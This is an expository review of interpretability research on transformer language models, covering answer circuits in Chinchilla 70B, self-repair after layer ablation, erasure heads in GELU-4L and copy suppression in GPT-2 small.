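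In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) use the attention weight after the softmax to account for competition between positions. They begin with the components that have a direct effect on the answer. For each attention head they reach, they split every earlier component's output into pieces along the directions to which that head's queries and keys are sensitive, then remove the most influential pieces until the attention weight drops below a threshold. They next trace the components that produced the removed pieces.

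On the name task in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. Head 9.9 moves the name in both, but the signals reaching its queries differ markedly. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a feature on "Kelly" that a language model describes as "second item in a parallel pair". S-Inhibition head 8.6 writes the same feature at "to", and 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. When the indirect object comes first, that feature doesn't help, and the circuit relies on more general cues about parallel structure and repetition. Franco and colleagues call such descriptions suggestive. If the trace is right, though, the keys at the indirect object carry information about the task when that name comes second. Wang and colleagues had set those keys aside without testing them.

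## Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla 70B

The name movers in GPT-2 small copy a name, and other heads determine which name they attend to. Lieberum and colleagues found a similar division of work when Chinchilla 70B, which has roughly 600 times as many parameters, answers a multiple-choice question with a letter. They measured both the direct and the total effect of 45 components, so the two scores can be compared side by side in a large model.

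### The task

The questions come from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark with subjects ranging from high school biology to professional accounting. Each prompt gives a question and four options labelled (A) to (D), then ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. The model has to identify the right option and then find its letter.

Smaller Chinchilla models fail to identify the correct answer's letter. With five solved examples in the prompt, the 7B model chooses the right letter 26% of the time, about chance, but scores 32% when the researchers compare the probabilities of the options' text instead. The 70B model scores 68% by letter and 65% by text. Lieberum and colleagues also wrote questions that require no knowledge, only matching a word fragment to one of the options. On these, the smaller models spread their probability evenly over the four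 letters, so they had learned to answer with a letter but could not tell which one was correct.

The study examined how Chinchilla 70B gets from the correct option to its letter, not how it knows the facts. It used six topics on which the model does well, and the prompts contained no solved examples.

### Forty-five components with a direct effect

For every head and MLP at the final token, the researchers computed the DLA for the correct letter, subtracted the component's mean DLA over A, B, C and D, and averaged the result over 128 prompts. A few components had fairly large scores, and a long tail had small ones. Of the 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs, the 45 highest-scoring components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the summed positive direct effect. This sum excludes components with negative scores, so the 80% is a share of the positive contributions to the correct letter, not of the final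 margin.

Lieberum and colleagues measured how much the 32 heads draw from each token by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, because a head can attend strongly to a token and move almost nothing from it. The heads fell into loose groups. "Correct letter" heads attend from the final token to the label of the right option and raise that letter's logit. One of them, L40 H62 (layer 40, head 62), has the largest direct effect of any head in the model. Other heads attend about equally to all four labels, or mostly to one particular label whichever answer is right. A last group, late in the network, attends to the final few tokens and may amplify information already there, though Lieberum and colleagues infer this only from the heads' position and attention patterns.

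Most of the 13 MLPs contributed strongly when one or two particular letters were correct, and had little effect or even a harmful one when another letter was correct. Averaging over all questions hides this difference. If the four letters are correct equally often, an MLP that adds 2.0 when the answer is B and nothing otherwise has the same average, 0.5, as one that adds 0.5 every time.

### Comparing the two scores

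To measure a component's total effect, Lieberum and colleagues ran the model on one question and inserted the component's output from a second question with a different correct letter. They then recorded how much the score of the *second* question's correct letter rose, again net of the mean over the four letters. A positive total effect means that the inserted output pushes the model toward the answer to the question it came from. They call this direction "de-noising" because the inserted output supports the answer being scored.

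The total effects followed the direct effects "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, while head L24 H18 had a small direct effect and a very large total effect.

The shortfall for the top two is probably larger than the raw comparison suggests. Suppose a head treats all letters alike, adding 0.9 to the correct letter's net score and −0.3 to each of the others. If the first question's answer is A and the second's is C, the swap raises the head's contribution to C from −0.3 to 0.9. If later components did not respond and the normalisation scale stayed fixed, the total effect would be 1.2, a third larger than the DLA of 0.9.

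Total effects also varied widely between prompts. Over 1,024 prompts, L30 H26 had a median total effect of zero but a substantial effect on some of them. When B was the correct letter, almost all of the 45 components had a negative total effect, which the researchers could not explain. They recommend removing components with low total effects from a list like this one, because later components may cancel what those components write. However, they kept all 45 because the total effects were so erratic.

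### Why the largest direct effects might shrink

Lieberum and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the top two components but test none. One is that later layers calibrate the model's confidence by weakening logits that are too strong. If so, these layers would counteract a large increase in a letter's logit in ordinary runs as well as patched ones.

They raise backup behaviour mainly to explain the odd results for individual letters, but it could also reduce the total effects of the top two. As with GPT-2's backup name movers, the swap itself would cause later components to write more for the original answer. Both explanations predict a negative indirect effect, so the size of the gap doesn't distinguish between them.

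The swap itself might also disturb the model, because the inserted vector comes from a different question, often of a different length, and later components receive a mixture that no normal prompt would produce. One could estimate this disturbance by swapping outputs between questions with the *same* correct letter, but the paper reports no such control.

The remaining candidate is the normalisation scale, which DLA holds fixed. The Chinchilla paper reports that patching one component barely changes the scale, which makes this candidate less likely, but it gives no figure for the two components in question. A later study of ordinary text measured the scale's contribution directly.

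In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) let the normalisation scale change in both measurements. They gave Llama 3.2 1B MMLU questions and told it to answer as, for example, a "good student" or a "sharp student". They selected questions the model got right under one persona and wrong under the other, and inserted outputs from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one. To isolate the direct effect, they swapped a component's output in the final residual stream just before normalisation. Like Lieberum and colleagues, they subtracted the mean over the four answer letters when calculating their score.

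The early MLPs had large total effects, but only MLPs near the end of the network had any direct effect. Token position explains much of this difference. Patching the first MLP layer only at the persona word, where its output can have only indirect effects, had nearly the same effect as patching it at every position.

### How L24 H18 affects the answer

In these prompts, each label comes before the text of its option. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the residual stream at the label "B" can't contain information about the text of option B. A correct letter head that attends to the right label must therefore use information from elsewhere to select it.

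It could come from the keys at other labels, since the stream at "C" can already hold information about whether A or B was right. Lieberum and colleagues think that L30 H45 may use something like this. To check the correct letter heads, they split each query $q$ and key $k$ into its average over prompts, $q_\mu$ or $k_\mu$, and the part specific to the prompt, $q_\delta$ or $k_\delta$. The product that determines attention is then

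$$(q_\mu + q_\delta)\cdot(k_\mu + k_\delta).$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms. Only the product of the two prompt-specific parts, $q_\delta\cdot k_\delta$, contained significant information about which letter was correct. The keys alone do not mark the right label, so something must put the choice into the query at the final token.

The researchers used path patching to identify which earlier components directly affect the queries of the correct letter heads. The sender was each earlier component's output at the final token, and the receiver was the query of a correct letter head. They replaced the sender's output with its output from a second question, let the replacement change only that query, and measured how much the head then attended to the second question's correct label and to the wrong ones. L24 H18 had the largest and most consistent effect.

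L24 H18 attends to the last tokens of the correct option's text, as do L19 H51 and L26 H20, which also had strong effects on the queries. Sometimes these heads split their attention between options, which may reflect uncertainty about the answer. These "content gatherers" carry information from the chosen option to the final token, where it leads the correct letter heads to attend to the matching label. Their role is close to that of the S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2, but they steer attention towards the right letter rather than away from the wrong name.

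This explains how L24 H18 can have a small direct effect and a large total effect. The path patching measured attention, not logits, so the evidence for the size of the route is less complete than the evidence that it exists. A more decisive test would be to swap L24 H18 while holding the correct letter heads' queries fixed, and measure how much of its total effect remained.

The researchers measured total effects only for the 45 components with high direct effects. These included L24 H18 but apparently not L19 H51 or L26 H20. Of the 32 heads in the paper's catalogue, only L24 H18 and L28 H23 draw much from the question or the option text. A search that starts with DLA can therefore miss heads that gather content until someone traces the inputs to the heads it found.

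### What the correct letter heads copy

For a correct letter head to work, the label it attends to must also encode the letter's identity. Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each head would raise a letter's logit if it attended only to that letter's label, using the residual stream at different depths. This potential contribution grew steadily through the network. Most of it came from MLPs, mainly after layer 15, whether or not the letter was the right answer. These MLPs have no direct effect because they act at the labels, but without them a correct letter head would have little to copy.

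How the heads choose a label is also harder to describe than their name suggests. Three dimensions of the queries and keys reproduced their attention on ordinary questions, and the researchers guessed that these dimensions encode "Nth item in a list". If so, the same dimensions should work with other labels, but they recovered only a third to a half of the loss when random capital letters replaced A to D. The heads seem to use both the option's place in the list and the particular letter. Lieberum and colleagues call the result "pretty messy" in an informal summary.

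### Similar heads in open models

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found a comparable gap between the two measures in Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers. They swapped outputs between two versions of the same question that placed the right option in different positions, which avoids much of the mismatch in the Chinchilla swaps. A single attention head in layer 24 accounted for most of the effect on the answer. But when they projected each layer's attention output onto the vocabulary, the increases in the correct letter's lead came from layers 26, 27 and 29.

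Wiegreffe and colleagues patched from prompts labelled A to D into prompts labelled 1 to 4, keeping the correct option in the same place, and the results pointed to layer 29 instead. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the answer and layer 29 the label at that position. That would match the relation between content gatherers and correct letter heads in Chinchilla, but they did not trace the route from one layer to the other. Olmo's MLPs differ from Chinchilla's because they raised all four letters together and did little to separate them.

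*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that Llama-3 answers correctly until a persuasive passage argues for a wrong option. Restoring one head in layer 17 to its output from the unpersuaded run had the largest effect on the probability of the right answer. This head copies information from whichever option token it attends to, and the passage changes where it attends by altering the representations of the option tokens. The passage therefore influences the head through the keys, whereas in Chinchilla the choice arrives through the query. This is possible because the passage comes before the options in the prompt, so heads in earlier layers can carry its content to them.

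### Patching all 45 components together

Lieberum and colleagues also replaced the outputs of all 45 components at once with the outputs those components produced on a second question, then scored the model on the second question's answer. They used 128 prompts for each correct letter. The swap recovered most of the accuracy and most of the loss (the average negative log probability of the right letter) that the model achieves when it reads the second question directly.

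This is the total effect of the whole set, which can differ considerably from the sum of 45 separate total effects. The swap fixes every member's output, so no member can compensate for a change in another. It also removes L24 H18's usual influence from the result, because it sets the correct letter heads' outputs to their values from the second question, whatever their queries contain. Components outside the set can still respond, so the experiment does not strictly isolate direct effects, to which the paper attributes the recovery.

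The inserted outputs already contain the second answer, because the model computed it while processing the second question. The result is good evidence that these 45 components are enough to carry an answer to the output on the six topics. It does not show that all of them are necessary, or how the model selected the option. The authors note that de-noising finds a cross-section of a circuit, a set of components that separates what comes before it from what comes after. They leave open how the model summarises an option at its last token and how the content gatherers recognise the right one. They guess that a content gatherer's query is a compressed version of the question, which the head matches against each option.

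More recent work on smaller models suggests that much of the choice happens before the final token. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained linear classifiers to read the answer from the residual streams of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. In the middle layers, a classifier at the newline after the last option could already predict which option the model would choose. When the researchers reassigned the letters, this classifier still identified the option's place in the list but not its new letter. The letter became readable only later, close to where the model answers.

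A classifier can read information that the model does not use. Patching only the directions that the classifier used had almost no effect at that newline, but a strong effect at the final token. Wong and colleagues then patched the full residual stream at the newlines after the two options they had swapped. This restored between 18% and roughly all of the original answer's lost logit, depending on the model and on how they matched the options. The stream at those earlier positions therefore affects the answer, although any head's contribution there has a direct effect of zero.

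## Removing attention layers in Chinchilla 7B

Lieberum and colleagues suspected that later layers in Chinchilla 70B were weakening or replacing what the strongest components wrote, but did not test this. McGrath and colleagues looked for such responses in a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. They removed one whole attention layer or MLP at a time and recorded how the contribution of every later layer changed. Because they never removed individual heads, their attention results concern the combined output of all the heads in a layer.

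### Scoring each layer twice

Each prompt is a factual statement for the model to complete. For example, a prompt might name the baseball player Honus Wagner and continue "professionally plays the sport of". The researchers used 1,209 prompts, which they say came from Counterfact, a dataset for testing edits to a model's stored facts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* gives the same count for Known-Facts, a set of true statements released with an editing method called ROME, so the prompts may have come from that set.

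For each prompt, McGrath and colleagues measured the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token, minus the mean logit over the vocabulary. They scored every attention layer and MLP in two ways, both at the final position. They used the DLA of the layer's whole output to approximate the layer's direct effect. To approximate its total effect, they replaced that output with the layer's output on each of 15 other prompts and averaged the changes in the logit.

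They expected the ablation score to be at least as large as the DLA, because ablating a layer removes its direct contribution to the output and should also disrupt any later layer that uses what it computed. Instead, the DLA was larger on most prompts and in most layers, and the two scores correlated well only in the late layers.

The ablation applies only at the final position, so it doesn't change the layer's outputs at earlier tokens, such as those of the name "Honus Wagner". A small total effect therefore doesn't show that the layer contributes little to recalling the fact.

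### Re-scoring the later layers

To find where the model compensated for a missing layer, the researchers computed the DLA of every layer in the intact run, ablated one layer, let everything after it respond, and recomputed every DLA. The ablated layer's own DLA should fall to about zero. It did on average across the 15 replacements, although individual replacements varied widely. Any other difference between the two sets of DLAs comes from later layers.

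In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer than it had in the intact run. The other later attention layers barely changed. The researchers named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrows its heads. They admit the name fits loosely, since the later layers on average restore less than the ablation removes.

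After the ablation, several later MLPs lowered the answer's logit less than they had in the intact run. This weaker erasure raises the logit, just as extra writing by layer 20 does.

The other attention layers might still use the information layer 18 normally supplies. Layer 20 could be replacing that information as well as the missing logits, in which case we would not expect the layers after it to change. McGrath and colleagues note that testing this would require ablating several layers together.

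### A toy model of erasure and self-repair

Two quite different mechanisms can make a total effect vanish. McGrath and colleagues illustrate them with

$$y = x + f(x,u),$$

where $u$ is the input, $x$ is what an early component writes, and $f$ is what a later component writes in response. In the intact run $x = u$. The ablation sets $x$ to zero, and the total effect is zero if $y$ stays the same. One way to get this is erasure, with $f = -x$. The other is self-repair, where $f$ is 0 if $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise. With $u = 2$:

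| Mechanism | Run | $x$ | $f$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Intact | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Erasure | Ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | Intact | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Self-repair | Ablated | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Under both mechanisms, the early component has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 0, and $f$ rises by 2 after the ablation. But the output stays at 0 under erasure and at 2 under self-repair.

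The self-repair rule works like a switch that preserves the output only if the ablation sets $x$ to exactly zero. Halving $x$ would give $y = 1 + 2 = 3$. A smoother rule, $f = u - x$, matches both self-repair rows of the table and keeps $y$ at 2 for any value of $x$. An experiment that compares only the intact run with a full ablation cannot distinguish the two rules.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* raises this objection to earlier ablation studies and tests it by changing a component in steps. In each of four instruction-tuned models that judged whether statements were true, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons gradually from their normal values to their values for the opposite verdict and measured 81 later units, mostly the size of a neuron. For 68 of these units, the contribution to the verdict followed a roughly straight line with a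 slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 opposed the moved neurons. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the results at two settings in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

On this account, later components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and ablation lifts that opposition. The smooth rule fits this account better than the switch does. But the evidence for the straight lines in these four models comes from a single task, and the researchers chose units that write words about truth or falsity. This evidence does not rule out that other components switch on only after an ablation.

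### How much the later layers restore

McGrath and colleagues add up the changes in the DLAs of all later layers and call the sum the compensatory effect (CE). CE is the indirect effect with its sign reversed, so the total effect is the direct effect minus CE when the normalisation scale is fixed.

The researchers computed CE for every layer on every prompt. For each attention layer, they fitted a straight line that predicts CE from the layer's direct effect across the 1,209 prompts. The fit was best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. The 92% measures how predictable the compensation is, not how much of the loss it restores. If later layers restored exactly a tenth of the loss on every prompt, the line would explain 100% of the variance.

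The slope of the line gives the share of the lost logits that later layers restored. It was below one for every layer after layer 13, so compensation was incomplete. For the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the share was about 70%. At that rate, a layer with a direct effect of 2.0 would have a total effect of about 0.6.

Early layers show the opposite pattern, with large total effects and almost no direct effect. Their compensatory effect is negative because later layers depend on them and contribute less to the answer when they are removed. The researchers had expected this to happen wherever a layer was removed. Nearly all of the last layers' effect is direct, because there is almost nothing after them whose output could change.

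### Attention that writes more, MLPs that erase less

The compensatory effect has two parts, one from later attention layers and one from later MLPs. When early layers were ablated, the attention part was larger. By layer 22, changes in the MLPs predicted the compensatory effect much better than changes in attention did, and at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLPs erasing less. The paper attributes the 92% at layer 23 to "the Hydra effect", which was named for attention layers taking over for one another, but that figure mostly reflects MLPs.

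The distinction matters when interpreting a small total effect. Suppose an attention layer adds 2.0 to the answer and later MLPs subtract 1.4 in response. Ablation gives 0.6, which is the layer's net addition in the intact model and a fair measure of the difference it makes. Suppose instead that a later attention layer adds 1.4 only when the first layer is missing. Ablation again gives 0.6, but in the intact model the whole 2.0 reaches the output. The low ablation scores around layer 23 are therefore less misleading than they would be if attention had compensated.

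McGrath and colleagues interpret the late MLPs as negative feedback on the model's leading candidate for the next token. If that is right, some of these MLPs may have no clear meaning in terms of the input text, because they react to the model's intermediate result. This feedback also makes a layer's DLA harder to interpret, since a later MLP may undo part of what the layer wrote.

Newer work has found evidence of cancellation between layers in unablated models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers write, over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output pointed partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed how strongly one layer wrote, the next layer's correction changed roughly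 in proportion.

This supports the view that erasure is part of a model's ordinary operation, though it may not be the same erasure. The opposition Patrawala and colleagues found was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network and came from attention as well as MLPs. They also measured it over the whole residual stream rather than along one token's logit direction.

### Does a small ablation effect mean an unimportant layer?

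McGrath and colleagues warn against this inference. By their numbers, a layer with a direct effect of 2.0 and 70% compensation gets the same ablation score, 0.6, as a layer with a direct effect of 0.6 and no compensation.

They go further and claim that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation, but the regression supports only a weaker claim. With a slope of 0.7, a layer that contributes twice as much on one prompt as on another receives twice the compensation, but ablating it also has twice the net effect. Ablation should therefore still tend to show on which prompts a given layer matters most. Comparisons between layers are less reliable because the slope varies from layer to layer.

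The project began as an attempt to automate ablation studies. If a program picked components by total effect, its ranking would partly reflect how the model behaves after ablation. McGrath and colleagues think such a program could still work, because compensation is usually incomplete and leaves some signal.

Single ablations are much worse at finding the replacements. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well two rankings of the heads in GPT-2 small pick out the eight backup name movers. It used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.60, while ranking them by how much that effect grew once the three name movers were removed scored 0.94. The small effects of single ablations may be accurate for the intact model, but they show almost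 nothing about what the backups do after the name movers are removed.

### Which layer is responsible for the answer?

McGrath and colleagues ask which layer is responsible for the answer if layer 20 makes up for the loss of layer 18, but they don't settle the question. Rushing and Nanda similarly ask whether a component is irrelevant or "important yet compensated for" if it has a high direct effect but its loss is perfectly repaired.

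In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) compares the situation to a standard puzzle in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Billy's rock would otherwise have broken it, so the breaking does not depend on Suzy's throw, yet she still seems to have broken the bottle. Philosophers call this preemption, and Mueller counts both backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples. He argues that single ablations would find the first cause but not its replacement. That holds when compensation is partial, as it was in Chinchilla. If compensation were complete, ablating the first cause would not change the output, and single ablations would miss both causes.

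McGrath and colleagues suggest that Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality could help. One version of the theory lets us hold some facts as they actually were while we ask what difference a cause made. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw was the cause. The matching test in a network removes a layer while keeping all later layers at their intact values, which measures the layer's direct effect. By that standard, layer 18 is responsible for what it adds in the intact run, and the extra contribution from layer 20 occurs in a different run.

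Erasure fits another of Mueller's examples better. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a layer's output can strongly favour a token and also cause an MLP to cancel most of that output. The layer's direct effect is then high, but it would be odd to attribute the answer entirely to the layer when its own output triggered the cancellation.

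### The dropout argument

Wang and colleagues had guessed that GPT-2's backup heads came from dropout. Chinchilla 7B also shows self-repair, though its developers trained it without dropout or any scheme that randomly skips layers, so self-repair can arise without dropout. McGrath and colleagues say that this disproves the hypothesis, but dropout could still have encouraged the backups in GPT-2. Testing that would require training the same model with and without dropout.

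Dropout may even reduce erasure. The two model families in which Patrawala and colleagues found no correction between adjacent layers were GPT-2 and Phi. They suggest that dropout could be the reason, but they did not test this either.

It is puzzling that a model trained without dropout would use parameters to compensate for damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks a component, which gives an advantage to networks that can compensate. If *Every Ablation Is a Dose* is right, compensation need not have developed as protection, though we would still have to explain why later components oppose earlier ones.

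### What a layer's score can hide

A layer's DLA is the sum of its heads' DLAs. If one head adds 2.0 to the answer and another subtracts 1.5, the layer scores 0.5 and looks minor. Ablating the layer removes both heads, and later layers could respond very differently to that than to losing either head alone.

The same problem affects the layers that compensate. When attention layer 20 contributes more to the answer, one of its heads may have become more active, several may have changed slightly, or a head that was suppressing the answer may have weakened. McGrath and colleagues leave open what these heads detect in the residual stream and whether the same heads compensate on different prompts. Their experiment therefore cannot identify any particular head as a backup for another.

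## Heads that subtract what earlier heads wrote

McGrath and colleagues found late MLPs that cancel part of what attention layers write, but they scored whole layers, so they could not tell whether individual heads do the same. Some heads in two smaller models do. In GELU-4L, several heads remove an early head's output from the residual stream on almost any text. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the logits of tokens that earlier components predict and that already appear in the text. DLA can be misleading about both kinds of head, for different reasons.

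### Measuring erasure in GELU-4L

GELU-4L has four layers with eight attention heads each and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Neel Nanda trained it on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024) searched the model for components whose output disappears from the residual stream before the last layer.

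Elhage and colleagues had pointed out that a transformer's heads and neurons together have many more dimensions than the residual stream they share. They speculated that some components manage this limited memory by clearing what earlier ones wrote, which gave a reason to expect heads that do this. Janiak and colleagues define erasure in three steps: a component writes a vector to the stream, later components use it, and then another component reads the vector and writes its negative.

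To measure how much of a vector $b$ is present in another vector $a$, they use the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

If $a$ is the stream at some layer, a ratio of 1 means that $b$ is fully present, and 0 means that nothing remains in the direction of $b$. If $a$ is a later head's output, a negative ratio means that the output has a component opposite to $b$.

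Over 300 samples of training text, head L0H2 (layer 0, head 2) gave the clearest result. The ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output, stayed there through layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 subtracted from L0H2's output. The median ratio for their combined output was −0.907, so they typically removed about 91% of what L0H2 had written. The middle half of the values ran from −1.13 to −0.70, so the six heads sometimes removed more than L0H2 had written.

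These heads might have written in that direction whether or not L0H2 had written anything. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the stream that the erasing heads use to compute their values. The heads still attended to the same positions, but the information they moved no longer included L0H2's vector. This raised the ratio after layer 2 from 0.12 to 0.91. The researchers estimate that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on this route. Even in the altered run, the ratio fell after layer 2, so later components probably erase some of the vector too.

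An erasing head takes its values from the positions it attends to, which may not include the position it writes to. It can cancel L0H2's output at the current position only if it attends there or if L0H2 writes something similar at the positions it does attend to. The latter is plausible because L0H2 seems to respond little to the words themselves. An earlier online version of *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* describes L0H2 as resembling a head that carries positional information, though its function is unclear.

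The evidence is strong for removal but weaker for memory management. The experiments do not identify any component that uses L0H2's vector before layer 2, or show that later components use the space freed by removing it.

### How one cancellation distorts two scores

Unembedding is linear, so a vector and its negative have opposite DLA scores. Suppose L0H2 adds 1.0 to the logit difference between two tokens and the erasing heads subtract 0.9 in response. According to DLA, L0H2 would appear to promote the first token and the erasing heads would appear to suppress it, although together they add only 0.1. Both scores are correct terms in the sum that produces the logits, but it is a mistake to treat them as separate predictions about the next word.

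Janiak and colleagues looked for this pattern at every position in 30 text samples, about 30,000 positions. They scored the heads on the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens. In the online version, L0H2's DLA had a correlation of only −0.159 with the DLA of the erasing heads' whole output, possibly because these heads also have other functions. An ordinary DLA table could therefore fail to show most of the cancellation.

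To isolate the erasure, the researchers subtracted what the erasing heads output when they cannot read L0H2's vector. The remainder had a correlation of −0.702 with L0H2's DLA. The fitted line had a slope of −0.613, so on average these heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. This figure need not match the 91% from the projection ratio, which measures removal along L0H2's own direction rather than along the difference between two tokens' directions.

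They then wrote prompts to show how DLA could mislead someone in practice. They chose four tokens whose unembedding directions align with L0H2's output, and for each one they wrote a prompt that makes it the model's first choice:

| Prompt | First choice | Second choice | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom" | "top" | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State" | "University" | 1.89 |
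| The start of a Python class, ending in "def" | two underscores | "get" | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church" | "church" | 0.94 |

L0H2 has a substantial DLA in favour of the first choice on all four prompts. Replacing its input with input from 300 unrelated texts of the same length hardly changed its DLA, but greatly changed the scores of the other heads with the highest DLA on these prompts. L0H2's DLA on the cupboard prompt is therefore not evidence that the head helps the model work out that "bottom" contrasts with "top", since it favours "bottom" just as much when the text has nothing to do with cupboards.

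This test shows that L0H2 does not compute the answer from the prompt. It doesn't show that later heads cancel L0H2's contribution, because a head that always added 1.0 to "bottom" would give the same result even if nothing erased its output. The evidence for cancellation comes from the projection ratios and the correlation. Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 does not directly contribute to the four predictions. That may be slightly too strong, since a cancellation of 61% on average leaves some of its contribution in place, and they do not report L0H2's total effect on these prompts.

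Zero ablation gives a direct effect equal to the DLA, so it would repeat the misleading result. Resample ablation replaces L0H2's output with one that favours "bottom" about as much, so the direct effect is close to zero. This result would correctly show that the head's contribution does not depend on the prompt, but it could not reveal the erasure.

Janiak and colleagues recommend testing heads on prompts with different correct answers. A constant push towards "bottom" helps when "bottom" is right and hurts when "top" is right, so it tends to cancel out in the average. They also recommend using activation patching alongside DLA. Their evidence comes from one head in one small model, and they leave open how often early heads in larger models have high DLA scores for the same reason.

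### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small are the negative name movers, which lower the logits of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by reversing the sign of each head's output and repeating the copying test. The reversed heads put the original name among their top five tokens 98% of the time, against 12% for an average head treated the same way. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads help the model "hedge", which would reduce its loss when its prediction is wrong.

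McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7, which they call L10H7, on ordinary text. They found that its main behaviour has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. L10H7 attends from the current position to the earlier "love".
3. It writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes other continuations, such as "war", more likely.

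In the accompanying blog post *All's Fair in Love and Love*, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that GPT-2 small completes "All's fair in love and" with "love" when they ablate L10H7.

L10H7 works differently from the erasing heads in GELU-4L. Those heads receive an earlier head's vector through their values and write its negative. L10H7 receives the prediction through its query, which determines where it attends, and then gets the token to suppress from that token's earlier occurrence. If the predicted token has not appeared in the text, the head has no earlier occurrence to attend to.

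McDougall and colleagues checked the third step using the model's weights. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated how L10H7 would change the logits if it attended only to that token. They represented the token by the first MLP's output, which in GPT-2 small is often more useful to later layers than the original embedding. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. Among tokens in real text that received more than 10% of L10H7's attention, the figure was 78.2%.

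To check the second step, the researchers used each token's unembedding vector as the query, as if the model were predicting that token, and compared it with the keys for the whole vocabulary. The token's own key was the best match in 95.7% of cases. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that attends to other copies of the current token might also score well. When the researchers repeated the test with the current token's representation as the query, the match was much weaker, which suggests that L10H7 attends to copies of the predicted token instead.

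### How much of the head's behaviour this explains

The weights show what the head can do under simplified conditions. To find out how often it does this, McDougall and colleagues used OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of completions where L10H7 had the greatest effect. These completions accounted for half of the head's benefit to the model.

A completion counted as copy suppression if a token from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before L10H7, among the two tokens L10H7 attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. In the sample, 80% of completions met all three conditions.

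A second test covered the head's effect on the whole text. The researchers designed an ablation that removes everything L10H7 does except copy suppression:

- At each position, they kept the information that the head moved from the 5% of source tokens that the model most strongly predicted there. They replaced what it moved from other tokens with an average.
- From the information they kept, they retained only the part that lowered the source token's own logit.

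They compared the result with mean ablation of the head's whole direct effect. Their measure was the KL divergence $D$, which is zero when an ablation leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged and grows as they move away from the original ones. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is then

$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean ablation}}} = 76.9\%.$$

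The share was 88.1% on the 1% of completions where mean ablation changed the output most. Both ablations alter only L10H7's direct effect on the output, which is reasonable because most of the head's effect on the loss is direct.

The 76.9% figure depends on the metric. KL divergence gives most weight to tokens to which the model assigns high probability, which are the ones the special ablation preserves. The figure rises to 82% when the metric is the average change in loss, but falls to 45% if increases and decreases in loss do not cancel. Several other late heads also kept more than half of their effect under just one of the two restrictions, although none scored as high as L10H7 under both. A moderately high score on part of this test is therefore weak evidence that a head suppresses copying.

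The account also explains where L10H7 attends better than why it attends there. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated its attention using only the part of the query input along each token's unembedding direction, they preserved just 25% of the head's effect. Counting related words and fitting two extra numbers for every token raised the figure to 61%. Related words matter because the head often suppresses a different form of the token it attends to, such as "prison" after "prisons". In the blog post, they write that they had long believed the unembedding direction was the main input to the query, until this experiment showed otherwise.

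### When the name movers are missing

In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary", and L10H7 and L11H10 respond by attending to "Mary" and lowering its logit. McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to these two heads with outputs from sentences containing three unrelated names. The two heads then almost stopped singling out the correct name. On average, L10H7 gave the indirect object only 0.08 more attention than the first mention of the subject, and L11H10 gave it 0.0006 more.

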